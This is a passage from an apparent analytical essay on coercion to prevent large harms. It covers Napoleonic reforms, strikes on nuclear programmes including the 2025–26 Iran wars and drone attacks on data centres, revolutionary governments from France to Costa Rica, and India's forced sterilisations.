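| 1800 | 11.8% | 8.5% | 3.3 |
| 1850 | 15.0% | 12.4% | 2.6 |
| 1900 | 43.6% | 35.6% | 8.0 |

Some unoccupied states, such as Baden, reformed on their own, partly out of fear of France. To isolate the effect of imposed reform, Acemoglu and colleagues scored each place by the average number of years that four reforms had been in force. They then used the length of French occupation to predict these scores, and the predicted scores to explain urban growth. Starting all four reforms ten years earlier was associated with an increase of about three percentage points in the share of the population living in towns.

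The evidence is suggestive but thin. A gap of three points already existed in 1800, when the French had held the Rhineland for only about five years and had not yet taken over most of the other territories. Other advantages of western Germany could also explain the later growth, although the estimates changed little when the researchers left out the coal-rich Ruhr, and grew larger when they adjusted for distance from Paris. The direct estimate of the effect of occupation is borderline significant when large states count for more, and could easily be due to chance when all states count equally. Acemoglu and colleagues are more confident that the reforms did no lasting economic damage than that they did good.

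Even this weaker conclusion counts against the view that reform by force always fails. It also casts doubt on the idea that destroying independent centres of power is always harmful, since those destroyed here included guilds that had kept outsiders out of trades and noble courts that had kept people under separate laws. But faster urban growth does not mean less killing or a ruler who is easier to remove. The occupiers also plundered the Rhineland, and the study does not weigh that suffering against the later growth.

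The fate of the reforms depended on who governed after Napoleon's defeat. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old dynasties returned and repealed most of them. In the Rhineland, which passed to Prussia, people who had gained from the new laws fought successfully to keep them. The Rhinelanders got the benefits of the reforms without keeping the occupiers because a coalition of other states had driven the French out. If nobody could drive a group out, people would have no such way to keep its useful measures while ending its rule.

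### Bombing nuclear programmes

A state that bombs a nuclear programme usually wants only to delay a weapon rather than change the government. It may hope that something else will remove the danger in the meantime.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, lists the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or considered attacking, the nuclear programme of a country that had no nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so when they had already fought the other country, when its government was highly autocratic, or when the two had conflicting foreign policies. This makes the effect of strikes hard to measure, because countries with violent enemies also have the strongest reasons to want a bomb. If a country keeps trying to build one after an attack, it may be doing so for reasons it already had.

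Researchers therefore rely heavily on a few well-documented cases. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was about to start operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. For years many people regarded the raid as a model of successful prevention because Iraq never built a nuclear weapon.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on Iraqi sources to challenge this view in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the option of building a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, international inspectors visited it, and French technicians worked there. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme, with far more money and staff, to enrich uranium at sites inspectors didn't know about.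 By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Defenders of the raid can accept most of these facts. Braut-Hegghammer herself finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Saddam's motives predate the raid. Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied recordings of his private meetings, found that he was already talking in the late 1970s about how an Arab bomb would make a conventional war against Israel possible. If he would have started a weapons programme anyway, the raid deprived him of a reactor and set him back several years. The invasion of Kuwait then led to a war and to inspections that exposed and ended the hidden work.

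On this reading, the delay was valuable only because Saddam made an unrelated blunder before his scientists finished. Braut-Hegghammer has the better evidence about what the raid changed inside Iraq. It is harder to know what Saddam would have done with a working reactor if there had been no raid, but given his recorded ambitions, it is difficult to assume he would have used it only for civilian research.

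Israel's 2007 raid on a reactor that Syria was secretly building turned out better. Syria did not retaliate, and there is no good evidence that it restarted the programme before civil war broke out in 2011. Syria had one exposed facility and probably depended on North Korean help to build it, so one attack could remove most of the programme. Iran was a much harder target because it had several sites, some underground, and thousands of trained people.

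### The wars on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. Their twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium-enrichment plants that were known to be operating. The day before the bombing began, Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors had planned to visit it the day the bombing started. They still have not seen it, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material.

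Within nine months, an operation to stop a weapon had grown into an attempt to change who ruled Iran and how, although American leaders described the second war's aims in conflicting ways. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. President Trump urged Iranians to take over their government, and a week later he demanded unconditional surrender. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that regime change was the objective, as CFR's *Trump Should Defang Iran’s Government, Not Destroy It* records. Michael Doran, of the Hudson Institute, described the strategy as breaking the state's instruments of repression so that Iranians could overthrow or reform the government themselves and the United States would not have to run the country afterwards.

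The Iranian government survived the killing of Khamenei, although recent unrest had made its fall seem possible. Millions of Iranians had protested in January 2026, and the authorities had responded with killings and arrests. Itamar Rabinovich, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, wrote in Brookings' *After the strike* that the killing had set off no immediate popular revolt and that the radical core of the regime was taking charge. The Stimson Center (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that this was predictable, because people under bombardment tend to side even with a government they fear, and air strikes alone cannot topple one.

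This outcome is consistent with both statistical studies. Even if a killing raised the chance of democracy by 13 percentage points, democracy would still be an unlikely result. The attackers also removed a leader but left the institutions around him in place, the approach Downes and Monten found least likely to work. It is too early to rule out a later change. Takeyh (2026), in *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*, expects another uprising and thinks it may have a better chance because the strikes have weakened the security forces.

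Iran's nuclear programme is harder to assess than it was before the bombing. The last estimate of its stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the first day of the 2025 war, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran has never disclosed what happened to this material and has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites since. In the quarter before November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Further strikes on nuclear facilities in 2026 have added to the uncertainty.

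In *The Iran War at Six Months* (Cook, Hoffman and Ewers, 2026), experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, disagree about the war's results. Ed Husain thinks the Arabian Peninsula is safer "for now". Iran has lost much of its military power and the remaining sympathy of its Arab neighbours. He argues that a nuclear-armed Iran in control of the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil, would have been far worse. Steven Cook sees a strategic defeat for the United States unless it can reverse its losses. Trump had expected victory in four to six weeks. Six months later, shipping through the strait was badly disrupted, America's Gulf partners were exposed to attack, and Iran had a greater incentive than ever to build a bomb.

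Takeyh's account suggests how both could be partly right. The strikes destroyed large plants that took years to build, and Israeli officials now speak of "mowing the grass", meaning repeated bombing to buy time. But Khamenei had refused demands from the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's elite military force, to change Iran's nuclear policy. He expanded the programme gradually without ordering a weapon, partly because he respected American power and knew that foreign spies had penetrated his government. His successors have seen that restraint did not protect him. Takeyh expects them to avoid big underground plants and spread advanced centrifuges among many small workshops, hoping that a few escape detection.

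Husain's claim that Iran is now "denuclearized" goes beyond the evidence while the uranium is missing and inspectors can't look for it. It is also unproven that the war made an Iranian bomb more likely, since a stronger motive may not make up for ruined plants and dead or frightened scientists. Iraq's secret programme took most of a decade to come close to a bomb. If Iran's rulers have also decided to pursue one in secret, outsiders may not find out for years, because they have lost their best means of checking as a result of the bombing.

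The fighting has not ended either. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire, and the two sides signed a memorandum in June 2026, but they have repeatedly accused each other of violations. *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (AP, 2026) describes how the United States bombed Iran that month over stalled negotiations, and Iran fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan. *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the two countries exchanged fire again at the end of June, after an attack on a commercial ship, and again agreed to stop.

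By 4 December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, the United States was blockading Iran's ports and had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels. Iran was insisting on seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, and American forces had destroyed two mine-laying sea drones within a week. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government. A twelve-day campaign against a handful of sites had led to a conflict that, almost eighteen months later, had no agreed end.

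### Data centres as targets

The 2026 war also included attacks on commercial data centres. In early March, Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company, reported that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. It described structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to data centres in other regions.

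Iran was retaliating against countries that work with the United States, not trying to prevent dangerous AI. Its attacks are still useful evidence about the proposals to sabotage or bomb a rival's data centres, including the MAIM scenario and the options in the CNAS report. Large computing sites are easy to find and hard to protect completely. Husain puts the Emirates' interception rate above 90%, but enough drones got through to shut down parts of a major cloud service.

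However, disabling buildings is easier than stopping the work inside them. A cloud customer with copies of its data elsewhere could carry on from another country, as could an AI developer with spare chips and a copy of its model. An attacker who wanted a lasting delay would have to find and hit most of the developer's computing power. The attacks also show that a state under bombardment can hit back at data centres in countries that did not order the original strike. If the United States bombed a Chinese AI project, US allies' data centres would be obvious targets for retaliation.

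## Case histories of revolutionary governments that kept or gave up power

People who overthrow their own government usually have to run the country afterwards, unlike a foreign state, which can bomb a target and leave. They often promise to govern only briefly. All five governments in the table began with such a limit, but only Portugal's officers and Costa Rica's junta gave up power roughly when they had said they would. A constituent assembly is an elected body that writes a constitution.

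| Government | Harm it was meant to stop | Promised limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1793 | Invasion and civil war | One month, later "until the peace" | The elected assembly kept renewing the mandate, then overthrew the leaders in July 1794 |
| Russia, 1917 | War and famine | Until a constituent assembly met | The party ruled until 1991 |
| Portugal, 1974 | Dictatorship and colonial war | An election within a year | Voters chose an assembly in 1975 and a government in 1976; officers kept a veto until 1982 |
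| Cuba, 1959 | Batista's dictatorship | Elections within a year | Castro never held a competitive national election |
| Costa Rica, 1948 | A stolen election | Eighteen months | The junta handed over on time |

### France: a one-month committee

The danger to France was real, although the revolutionaries had helped create it. In April 1792 the country's elected assembly declared war on Austria, and Prussia soon joined Austria. That August an uprising in Paris overthrew King Louis XVI, and a new assembly, the National Convention, declared a republic. By the spring of 1793 France was fighting most of its neighbours. In the Vendée, a region in the west, a revolt against conscription had grown into a civil war.

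The Convention set up the Committee of Public Safety on 6 April 1793 to speed up the war effort. The decree, which appears in Alpha History's *The Committee of Public Safety is formed (1793)*, kept the committee fairly weak. Its nine members belonged to the Convention and had to send it a written report every week. They could suspend ministers' decisions but could not order arrests, except of the government's own agents, and their mandate ran for one month. According to Archontology's *France*, the Convention extended this mandate again and again. Meanwhile the committee's powers grew:

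1. On 2 June 1793 armed Parisians surrounded the Convention and made it arrest 29 leaders of its more moderate republican faction, the Girondins. Several provinces revolted in response.
2. In July the Convention let the committee issue arrest warrants, and elected Maximilien Robespierre to it.
3. In September it authorised the imprisonment of loosely defined "suspects".
4. On 10 October it declared the government "revolutionary until the peace", shelving a democratic constitution that voters had approved that summer. The decree, printed in Alpha History's *The National Convention creates emergency government (1793)*, also put ministers and generals under the committee's supervision.
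5. In December it gave the committee more control over the deputies it had sent to govern the provinces.
6. In March and April 1794 the committee sent its critics on both sides to the guillotine, first the followers of Jacques Hébert, who wanted more repression, and then Georges Danton and his allies, who wanted less.

The October decree replaced a fixed end date with the condition that peace be reached, and the people running the war had a good deal of influence over when that would happen.

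The French Revolution's harshest law came after the worst danger had passed. *The Law of 22 Prairial Year II (10 June 1794)*, from the Center for History and New Media, notes that by June 1794 the threat of invasion, the civil war, the provincial revolts, the grain shortage and inflation had all eased. Robespierre and his allies still proposed the Law of 22 Prairial, which made death the only penalty for any offence before the Revolutionary Tribunal, the political court in Paris. The offences included spreading false news and trying to "inspire discouragement". Accused conspirators got no lawyer, and the court could usually skip witnesses if it had other proof, including "moral" proof. The socialist historian Jean Jaurès defended Danton's execution, but in *Socialist History of the French Revolution* he condemned this law for creating "terribly vague crimes" and leaving the accused with no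 means of defence.

In *The People's Justice*, Hesse (2026) counts more than 5,000 trials before the Paris tribunal and finds that over half ended in acquittal. But under the new law, the share of acquittals fell from about half to about a quarter, and the tribunal sent more than 1,300 people to the guillotine in seven weeks.

The law also alarmed deputies, who feared that the committee could now have them tried without the Convention's consent. On 26 July Robespierre denounced conspirators in the Convention and its committees but would not name them all, so many deputies had reason to think he meant them. The next day they shouted down his ally Saint-Just and ordered both men's arrest. Robespierre was guillotined on 28 July. Within days the Convention repealed the law, and it went on to replace a quarter of the committee every month.

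The Convention could legally have dismissed the committee at any monthly renewal, but the purge of June 1793 and the death of Danton had shown deputies what could happen to people who objected. They acted very late, once silence seemed more dangerous than resistance. Even so, without the Convention's power to dismiss the committee, many more people would probably have died under the law.

French courts passed 16,594 death sentences during the Terror, the political killing of 1793–94. The historian Donald Greer's total of 35,000 to 40,000 deaths, cited in lecture notes from the University of Trieste, adds people who died in prison or were killed without trial by soldiers and officials. According to the notes, this total largely leaves out the Vendée. World History Encyclopedia's *Reign of Terror* reports that army columns killed some 50,000 people there between January and March 1794. Adding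 the two figures gives about 90,000 deaths, or 0.3% of a population of roughly 28 million, although the counts may overlap.

Carvalho (2025), in *A historiografia do (T)terror na Revolução Francesa*, reports Hesse's argument that the American Revolution was at least as violent as the French, relative to population. Hesse's American figures come from a count of military casualties, so they are a poor guide to how many of its own citizens a government killed.

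### Whether danger or ideas drove the Terror

The historian François Furet argued that the Terror came from the revolutionaries' belief that the people had a single common will, which made anyone who opposed it an enemy and not just a rival. Gopnik, in *Headless Horsemen*, summarizes Furet's claim as being that the Revolution "was the Terror" from the beginning and did not turn into it by bad luck. Furet's follower Keith Baker dated the mistake to September 1789, when the assembly debated the king's veto and chose a theory of absolute popular sovereignty over one of limited government. Higonnet (2006), in *Terror, Trauma and the 'Young Marx' Explanation of Jacobin Politics*, objects that neither Furet nor Baker showed much interest in how such ideas spread through French society.

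The older explanation, which Alphonse Aulard made famous in the late nineteenth century, is that the Terror was a rational response to military danger. Geography gives this some support, since only 16% of the death sentences came from Paris and most of the others came from regions in revolt. Many recent historians also stress circumstances, though they see more confusion than calculation. *Questioning the Terror* (Age of Revolutions, 2022) discusses a book by Michel Biard and Marisa Linton, who describe an improvised response to one crisis after another. They argue that the men who overthrew Robespierre invented the idea of a "system of terror" to excuse their own part in the killing.

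Carvalho adds that the Girondins, whom the Terror later destroyed, had created many of its institutions, including the tribunal and the committee. The historian David Bell has replied that a persecution can be coherent even if it was unsystematic and nobody at the time called it "the Terror".

Military danger doesn't easily explain the law of 22 Prairial. Carvalho, who favours the recent work, accepts that death sentences peaked in June and July 1794, when the country was already safe. Sentences did peak then in Paris, partly because the government had moved most political trials there that spring. Across France, the killing was worst the previous winter, while the army was crushing the revolts. Beliefs alone can't explain the timing either, because the revolutionaries had talked about the will of the people since 1789 without executing thousands.

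Fear among the leaders explains more of the last phase. *The Choices of Maximilien Robespierre* (Linton 2015) describes a "politicians' terror" in which revolutionaries turned on colleagues they no longer trusted. Assassins had killed two deputies in 1793, and there were further attempts in May 1794, shortly before the new law. Friedrich Engels similarly described terror as mostly "useless cruelties perpetrated by frightened people to reassure themselves". Danger and ideology could both feed this fear, and Higonnet suggests that the theory of collective trauma might reconcile the two explanations.

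Robespierre's record is a warning against relying on a leader's good character, because the early evidence that he would give up power was about as strong as voters could have had. In May 1791 he tried to abolish the death penalty, and he persuaded the assembly to bar its members, including himself, from sitting in the next one. The following winter he opposed going to war, which made him somewhat less popular.

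The best argument for the revolutionary government is that it prevented a defeat that could have led to a massacre. In 1792 the commander of the invading army had threatened to destroy Paris if anyone harmed the royal family. The committee raised an army of nearly a million men, which, according to the encyclopedia article *Committee of Public Safety*, "effectively saved the republic". In February 1794 the Convention also abolished slavery in the French colonies. The likely alternatives were a restored monarchy, with reprisals, or a more moderate republic that might have lost the war. The risk of defeat is a good argument for conscription and food requisitions, which supplied the army, but a much weaker one for killing Danton or passing the law of 22 Prairial. The republic lasted only until 1804, and Napoleon had controlled it since his coup in 1799.

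### Russia: the assembly that met once

The old regimes in Russia and Portugal both collapsed during unpopular wars, in 1917 and 1974 respectively. In both countries, radical soldiers became a political force and the new rulers let voters elect a constituent assembly.

Russia's tsar abdicated in March 1917, after soldiers in the capital, Petrograd, joined the crowds they were supposed to suppress. The Provisional Government that replaced him kept fighting Germany and postponed land reform and the election of a constituent assembly. By autumn, soldiers were deserting and peasants were seizing estates. The Bolsheviks promised peace, land and bread, and on 7 November they took the capital. Their new government announced that it would rule until the assembly met.

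The election for Russia's Constituent Assembly began on 25 November 1917. The Socialist Revolutionaries, a party with mostly peasant support, won 38% of the vote and the Bolsheviks 23%. In December Lenin's government created the Cheka, a political police force. The assembly met on 18 January 1918 and declined to endorse the Bolsheviks' programme. Early the next morning, guards told the deputies to go home and did not let them back in. Troops had already shot at people marching in support of the assembly.

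Lenin argued that the result of the Constituent Assembly election was out of date. The Socialist Revolutionaries had split after drawing up their lists of candidates, so voters could not easily choose between the party's left wing, which supported him, and the rest. His objection had some merit, but even with separate lists the Bolsheviks and their allies would have been well short of a majority, and the government could have held a new election.

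The other checks disappeared over the next three years. The left-wing Socialist Revolutionaries resigned from the government in March 1918 over its peace treaty with Germany. In June the Bolsheviks began expelling other socialists from the soviets, the workers' and soldiers' councils in whose name they ruled. After a would-be assassin wounded Lenin in August, the Cheka shot thousands of prisoners and hostages. By early 1921 the Bolsheviks had largely won the civil war, yet they tightened control further. That March the army crushed a revolt by sailors at the Kronstadt naval base who were demanding free elections to the soviets, and the party congress banned organised factions within the party.

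Peasant revolts and hunger still threatened the Bolshevik government, and its leaders felt insecure. But the ban on factions had removed the last place where opponents could legally organise. When Stalin's colleagues came to fear him, they had no body left like the Convention, which Robespierre's colleagues had used to vote him out. Stalin could also denounce anyone who gathered support against him as a factionalist.

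The Bolsheviks took Russia out of the world war but did not prevent famine. About five million people died of hunger and disease in the famine of 1921–22, and several million more in the early 1930s, when Stalin forced peasants into collective farms. The civil war killed perhaps seven to ten million people, mostly through disease and hunger. That is several times the number of Russian soldiers who had died fighting Germany and its allies.

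The strongest defence of the Bolsheviks starts with how weak the alternatives were. An elected assembly without an army might not have lasted. General Lavr Kornilov had already sent troops towards Petrograd in September 1917. In November 1918, officers in Siberia overthrew an anti-Bolshevik government, which included former members of the assembly, and made Admiral Kolchak dictator. Anti-Bolshevik forces also carried out pogroms that killed tens of thousands of Jews. Later, the Soviet Union taught most of its people to read, industrialised, and did most of the land fighting against Nazi Germany, which planned to starve tens of millions of people in eastern Europe.

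The defeat of Hitler counts in the revolution's favour only if he would have come to power without a Soviet Union to campaign against, and if no other Russian government could have industrialised the country or resisted him. Both are doubtful. A dictatorship under Kolchak might well have been brutal, but only an extraordinarily brutal one would have killed as many people as Lenin's and Stalin's governments did.

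### Portugal: officers who could not agree

Portugal had been a dictatorship for almost half a century when officers of the Armed Forces Movement overthrew it on 25 April 1974. Most were captains and majors tired of fighting independence movements in Africa, where the wars had lasted thirteen years. The coup caused few deaths, and the officers promised an election within a year.

Portugal's new military rulers nearly lost control of the country before the election. General António de Spínola, the first president, wanted a slower withdrawal from the colonies and resigned in September 1974. In March 1975 his supporters attempted a coup, which failed and gave radical officers an excuse to nationalise the banks and create a powerful Council of the Revolution. The election still went ahead on 25 April 1975, and about 92% of registered voters took part. The Socialists won 38%, a centre-right party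 26% and the Communists less than 13%.

Radical officers did not accept that this settled who should govern. Prime Minister Vasco Gonçalves stayed close to the Communists, and crowds in the conservative north attacked Communist offices that summer. In August nine moderate officers published a manifesto for a pluralist democracy, and their allies soon forced Gonçalves out. In November building workers besieged the deputies in the assembly for more than a day. On 25 November left-wing paratroopers seized several air bases. Commandos under Colonel Ramalho Eanes defeated them, with only a few deaths. The assembly finished its constitution the following April. Voters then elected a parliament and, after that, chose Eanes as president.

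Portugal's outcome differed from Russia's partly because the Armed Forces Movement was not a party. When the Bolsheviks lost their election, honouring the result would have meant handing power to competitors. The Portuguese officers had put up no candidates, and before the vote they had made the main parties sign a pact that kept the military in politics for several years. They could therefore respect the result without losing all their power at once. The drawback was that unelected officers could veto laws until 1982.

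Russia's army was falling apart, and the units that mattered most, those around Petrograd, mainly supported the Bolsheviks or stayed neutral. Portugal's army was divided but still functioned. Radical officers controlled several units in and near Lisbon, while moderates held the commandos and the command in the north, so any faction that wanted to close the assembly had to expect armed resistance from other soldiers.

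Portugal's parties could also defend their election victory. Mário Soares's Socialists held mass demonstrations in Lisbon in July 1975, and the Catholic Church mobilised people in the north. In Russia, the Socialist Revolutionaries had more voters than the Bolsheviks, but most lived in villages far from Petrograd, and many had already taken the land they wanted. Their leaders also refused to use the few sympathetic regiments in the capital.

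Foreign governments also helped, although the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, nearly gave up on Portugal's moderates. He told Soares that he would be another Kerensky, the prime minister whom Lenin overthrew. The American ambassador in Lisbon persuaded Washington to support the moderates instead. West Germany's Social Democrats gave Soares's party money and advice, and the European Community offered loans on condition that Portugal kept moving toward democracy. The Soviet Union funded the Portuguese Communists but was reluctant to endanger its improving relations with the West. Russia's assembly had no such help in January 1918. Germany was threatening to advance, and Russia's former allies were mainly interested in keeping Russia in the war.

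The split in the army probably mattered most on 25 November, because neither votes nor foreign loans could stop paratroopers. But the election had given the moderate officers a cause that most of the country supported. Luck also helped. The Communist Party held back most of its followers that day, and a different decision could have started a civil war.

The officers ended both the dictatorship and Portugal's colonial wars, and few people in Portugal died as a result. Far more died in the former colonies. Portugal left Angola to three rival armies, whose war continued on and off until 2002 and killed hundreds of thousands. Indonesia invaded East Timor in December 1975, and at least 100,000 people died because of the occupation. The officers were not solely to blame, since other states armed the Angolan factions and Indonesia chose to invade. Without the coup, reformers inside the regime might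 have brought democracy a few years later, as they did in Spain after Franco died. But the colonial wars would probably have continued in the meantime, so the case for the coup remains strong.

### Cuba and Costa Rica: what winning a civil war allowed

Fulgencio Batista seized power in Cuba in March 1952, less than three months before an election he was likely to lose. Fidel Castro's guerrillas fought him from late 1956, and Castro promised in a 1957 manifesto to hold elections within a year of victory. Batista fled on 1 January 1959. His army collapsed, and a rebel force of a few thousand became the core of a new one.

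On 9 April 1959 Castro announced that the revolution would come first and elections later. In July he forced out the president he had helped to install, and in October he arrested Huber Matos, a rebel commander who had resigned over the growing influence of communists. Matos spent twenty years in prison. During 1960 the government took over the remaining independent newspapers and most large businesses, and on May Day Castro condemned elections altogether. By 1965 Cuba had a single legal party, which he and then his brother Raúl led until 2021.

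Castro postponed the elections in 1959, before Washington approved a plan to overthrow him. His defenders blame American hostility, and the postponement may still have been a precaution. In 1954 the United States had helped to topple Guatemala's elected president, whose own army abandoned him, and Castro's circle concluded that a revolution needed an army it could trust. In April 1961 the United States sponsored an invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. After that, any Cuban who asked for elections risked looking like an American agent.

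Costa Rica's civil war also began with a stolen election, although both sides alleged fraud. In February 1948 the opposition candidate, Otilio Ulate, won 55% of the presidential vote. Congress, where the losing candidate's allies had a majority, annulled the result. José Figueres, a landowner who had been preparing a revolt since 1947, defeated the government in 44 days. About 2,000 people died, or 0.25% of the population, close to the share killed in the French Terror.

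Figueres then governed through a junta, without a congress. He nationalised the banks, taxed wealth and banned the Communist party. Soldiers murdered six prisoners, several of them trade unionists, in December 1948. But the junta announced the abolition of the army that month and held an election for a constituent assembly a week later. Ulate's party won 34 of the 45 seats and Figueres's party only four. The assembly rejected the junta's draft constitution and wrote its own. Figueres handed power to Ulate on 8 November 1949 and won the presidency himself four years later with 65% of the vote.

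Figueres had fought to uphold Ulate's election victory. The two men had agreed in May 1948 that the junta would govern for eighteen months, so staying longer would have meant depriving Ulate of the presidency a second time. Figueres's forces were small, his radical measures had made him enemies among the rich, and the assembly election showed that few people would support him against Ulate. No Cuban politician had a claim like Ulate's, because Batista had cancelled the 1952 election. The older Cuban parties had also lost much of their credibility. Castro was so popular in 1959 that he would almost certainly have won a free vote, but he would then have faced a parliament, an opposition and another election.

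Castro and Figueres both got rid of the old army. Armies in Latin America were independent centres of power and had often threatened governments. Castro built a new army loyal to himself. Figueres did not replace the old one, which removed a danger to his junta but left him with less force to resist Ulate. When Figueres's opponents invaded from Nicaragua in December 1948, volunteers and diplomatic pressure from other American states stopped them. The invasion did not lead Figueres to cancel the handover of power to Ulate.

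Castro replaced Batista's dictatorship with a longer one. His government executed several hundred of Batista's police and soldiers within months, and estimates of political executions over the following decade run into the thousands. The strongest argument for the Cuban revolution is what it did for the poor. A 1961 campaign taught some 700,000 people to read, the government ended formal racial segregation, and Cubans eventually lived about as long as Americans. But Costa Ricans came to live at least as long under elected governments, and Cuba had already been among the healthier and more literate countries in Latin America. It is not obvious that either of the likely alternatives to Castro would have lasted sixty years. One was a junta of Batista's officers, and the other was a return of the older parties, which were corrupt but had governed through elections until 1952.

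Costa Rica's rebels restored the election result, and every president since 1949 has taken office through an election. But the likely alternative was not terrible. The losing candidate, Rafael Ángel Calderón, had introduced social insurance and labour rights during an earlier presidency, and the country had a long electoral tradition. Two thousand deaths was a heavy loss for removing a government of that kind. The case for the revolt depends on whether Calderón's party would have kept stealing elections, which nobody can know.

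### How much five cases can prove

Cases like these can disprove general rules. Figueres led a small armed group with no superior and gave up power, so such groups don't always keep it. All five governments set themselves a limit and three overran it, so a promise isn't enough. Promises aren't enough in promissory coups against elected governments either. A free election doesn't ensure that the winners will govern, since the Bolsheviks dissolved Russia's elected assembly within a day of its opening.

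We can't tell from five famous cases how often revolutionary governments keep or give up power, or separate the effects of causes that occurred together. In both Russia and Cuba, nobody could remove the new rulers, who destroyed independent power centres and fought foreign-backed enemies. Any one of these conditions might have been enough to produce a dictatorship. The paired countries also differed in other ways. For example, Portugal in 1974 was richer and more literate than Russia in 1917, and it had democratic neighbours that it hoped to join.

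The leaders' intentions may also explain some of these outcomes. Figueres may have left because he believed in elections, and Lenin may have closed the assembly because he didn't, in which case the constraints on them mattered less. Portugal is the best evidence that intentions don't explain every case. Some of its officers wanted to override the election and had soldiers to do it with, but other soldiers stopped them. Robespierre's fall in France is similar evidence, since he was forced out.

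## Case histories of coercion to prevent large harms

Most proposals to stop dangerous AI aim to prevent one specific harm, whereas revolutionaries usually want to change a country's whole system of government. Some governments have used force for similarly narrow purposes. India and China used it to slow population growth, and Britain used its navy to end the Atlantic slave trade. Between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, some people urged it to threaten war to stop other countries from building them, but it never did.

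### Forecasts of mass starvation

The American biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve. The book sold more than two million copies, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* records that Ehrlich recommended compulsory sterilisation for India and called it "coercion in a good cause". Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, adds that he wanted the United States to send helicopters and surgical instruments.

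Many experts shared this worry. By the end of the 1950s, Indian policymakers generally agreed that slower population growth would make the country richer, partly because of a study the World Bank had commissioned. The fear of famine was also reasonable. India depended on American grain in the mid-1960s, and tens of millions had starved in China between 1959 and 1961, though mainly because of Mao Zedong's policies.

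The famine that Ehrlich predicted for India never came. Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* describes how Indian farmers were learning at the time to grow three times as much wheat and twice as much rice on the same land. Ehrlich correctly predicted that the population would keep growing, but he underestimated how much food people could produce.

### India: eight million sterilisations in a year

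India had run a family-planning programme since 1951, and since the mid-1960s the central government had set each state a sterilisation target. Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* notes that some coercion predated the Emergency, which Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared in June 1975, soon after a court found her guilty of electoral malpractice. Her government jailed opponents and censored the press. It justified these powers by citing internal disorder, not population growth, but they made it much harder to object when officials began to sterilise people by force.

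Gandhi's son Sanjay, who held no government office, pushed the states to sterilise more people. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) describes how the pressure passed down to teachers, police officers and tax collectors, who often had weekly targets and could lose their pay or their jobs if they missed them. Some officials denied housing, irrigation or subsidised food to people who could not show a sterilisation certificate. Maharashtra's legislature passed a bill to allow compulsory sterilisation of couples with three or more children, but the central government did not approve it.

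The table gives figures for the year to March 1977 from India's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025).

| Area | Target | Sterilisations |
|---|---|---|
| All India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 |
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 |

The national total was more than three times the previous year's. About three-quarters of the operations were vasectomies. *The Legacy of Authoritarianism in a Democracy* (Sur, 2022) cites a survey in which 72% of the people sterilised in this period attributed their operation to the influence of government officials, and only 19% said they had decided for themselves. A later commission of inquiry received 1,774 reports of deaths linked to sterilisation, according to the ministry, although Pelras and Renk give 1,690. It also heard of more than 110,000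 operations on people who were ineligible because they were unmarried, were over 55 or had fewer than two children. In Uttar Pradesh alone, police recorded over 240 violent incidents connected with the programme, according to the BBC's *Indira Gandhi's Emergency*.

In January 1977 Gandhi unexpectedly called an election, released opposition leaders and lifted censorship, and the sterilisation drive stopped. Her Congress party lost in March. Sur estimates that the Emergency cost Congress about four percentage points of its vote share in later elections. Congress might have declined anyway as regional parties grew, so the better evidence of a backlash is that the states with the most coercion were more likely to vote the party out.

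India's quick correction also depended on luck. Gandhi had already postponed elections more than once, and nobody could have forced her to hold this one. Historians disagree about why she called it. A common explanation is that censorship had hidden her unpopularity from her. But once she called it, voters could remove her, and the new government could investigate the abuses and publish its findings. When she returned to power in 1980, she did not restart the drive.

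The correction was incomplete, as the central government kept setting targets for contraception until 1996 and the programme shifted from sterilising men to sterilising women. *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* describes how, in 2014, a team in the state of Chhattisgarh sterilised 83 women in an hour and a half in an abandoned hospital, and 54 more two days later. At least 13 women died.

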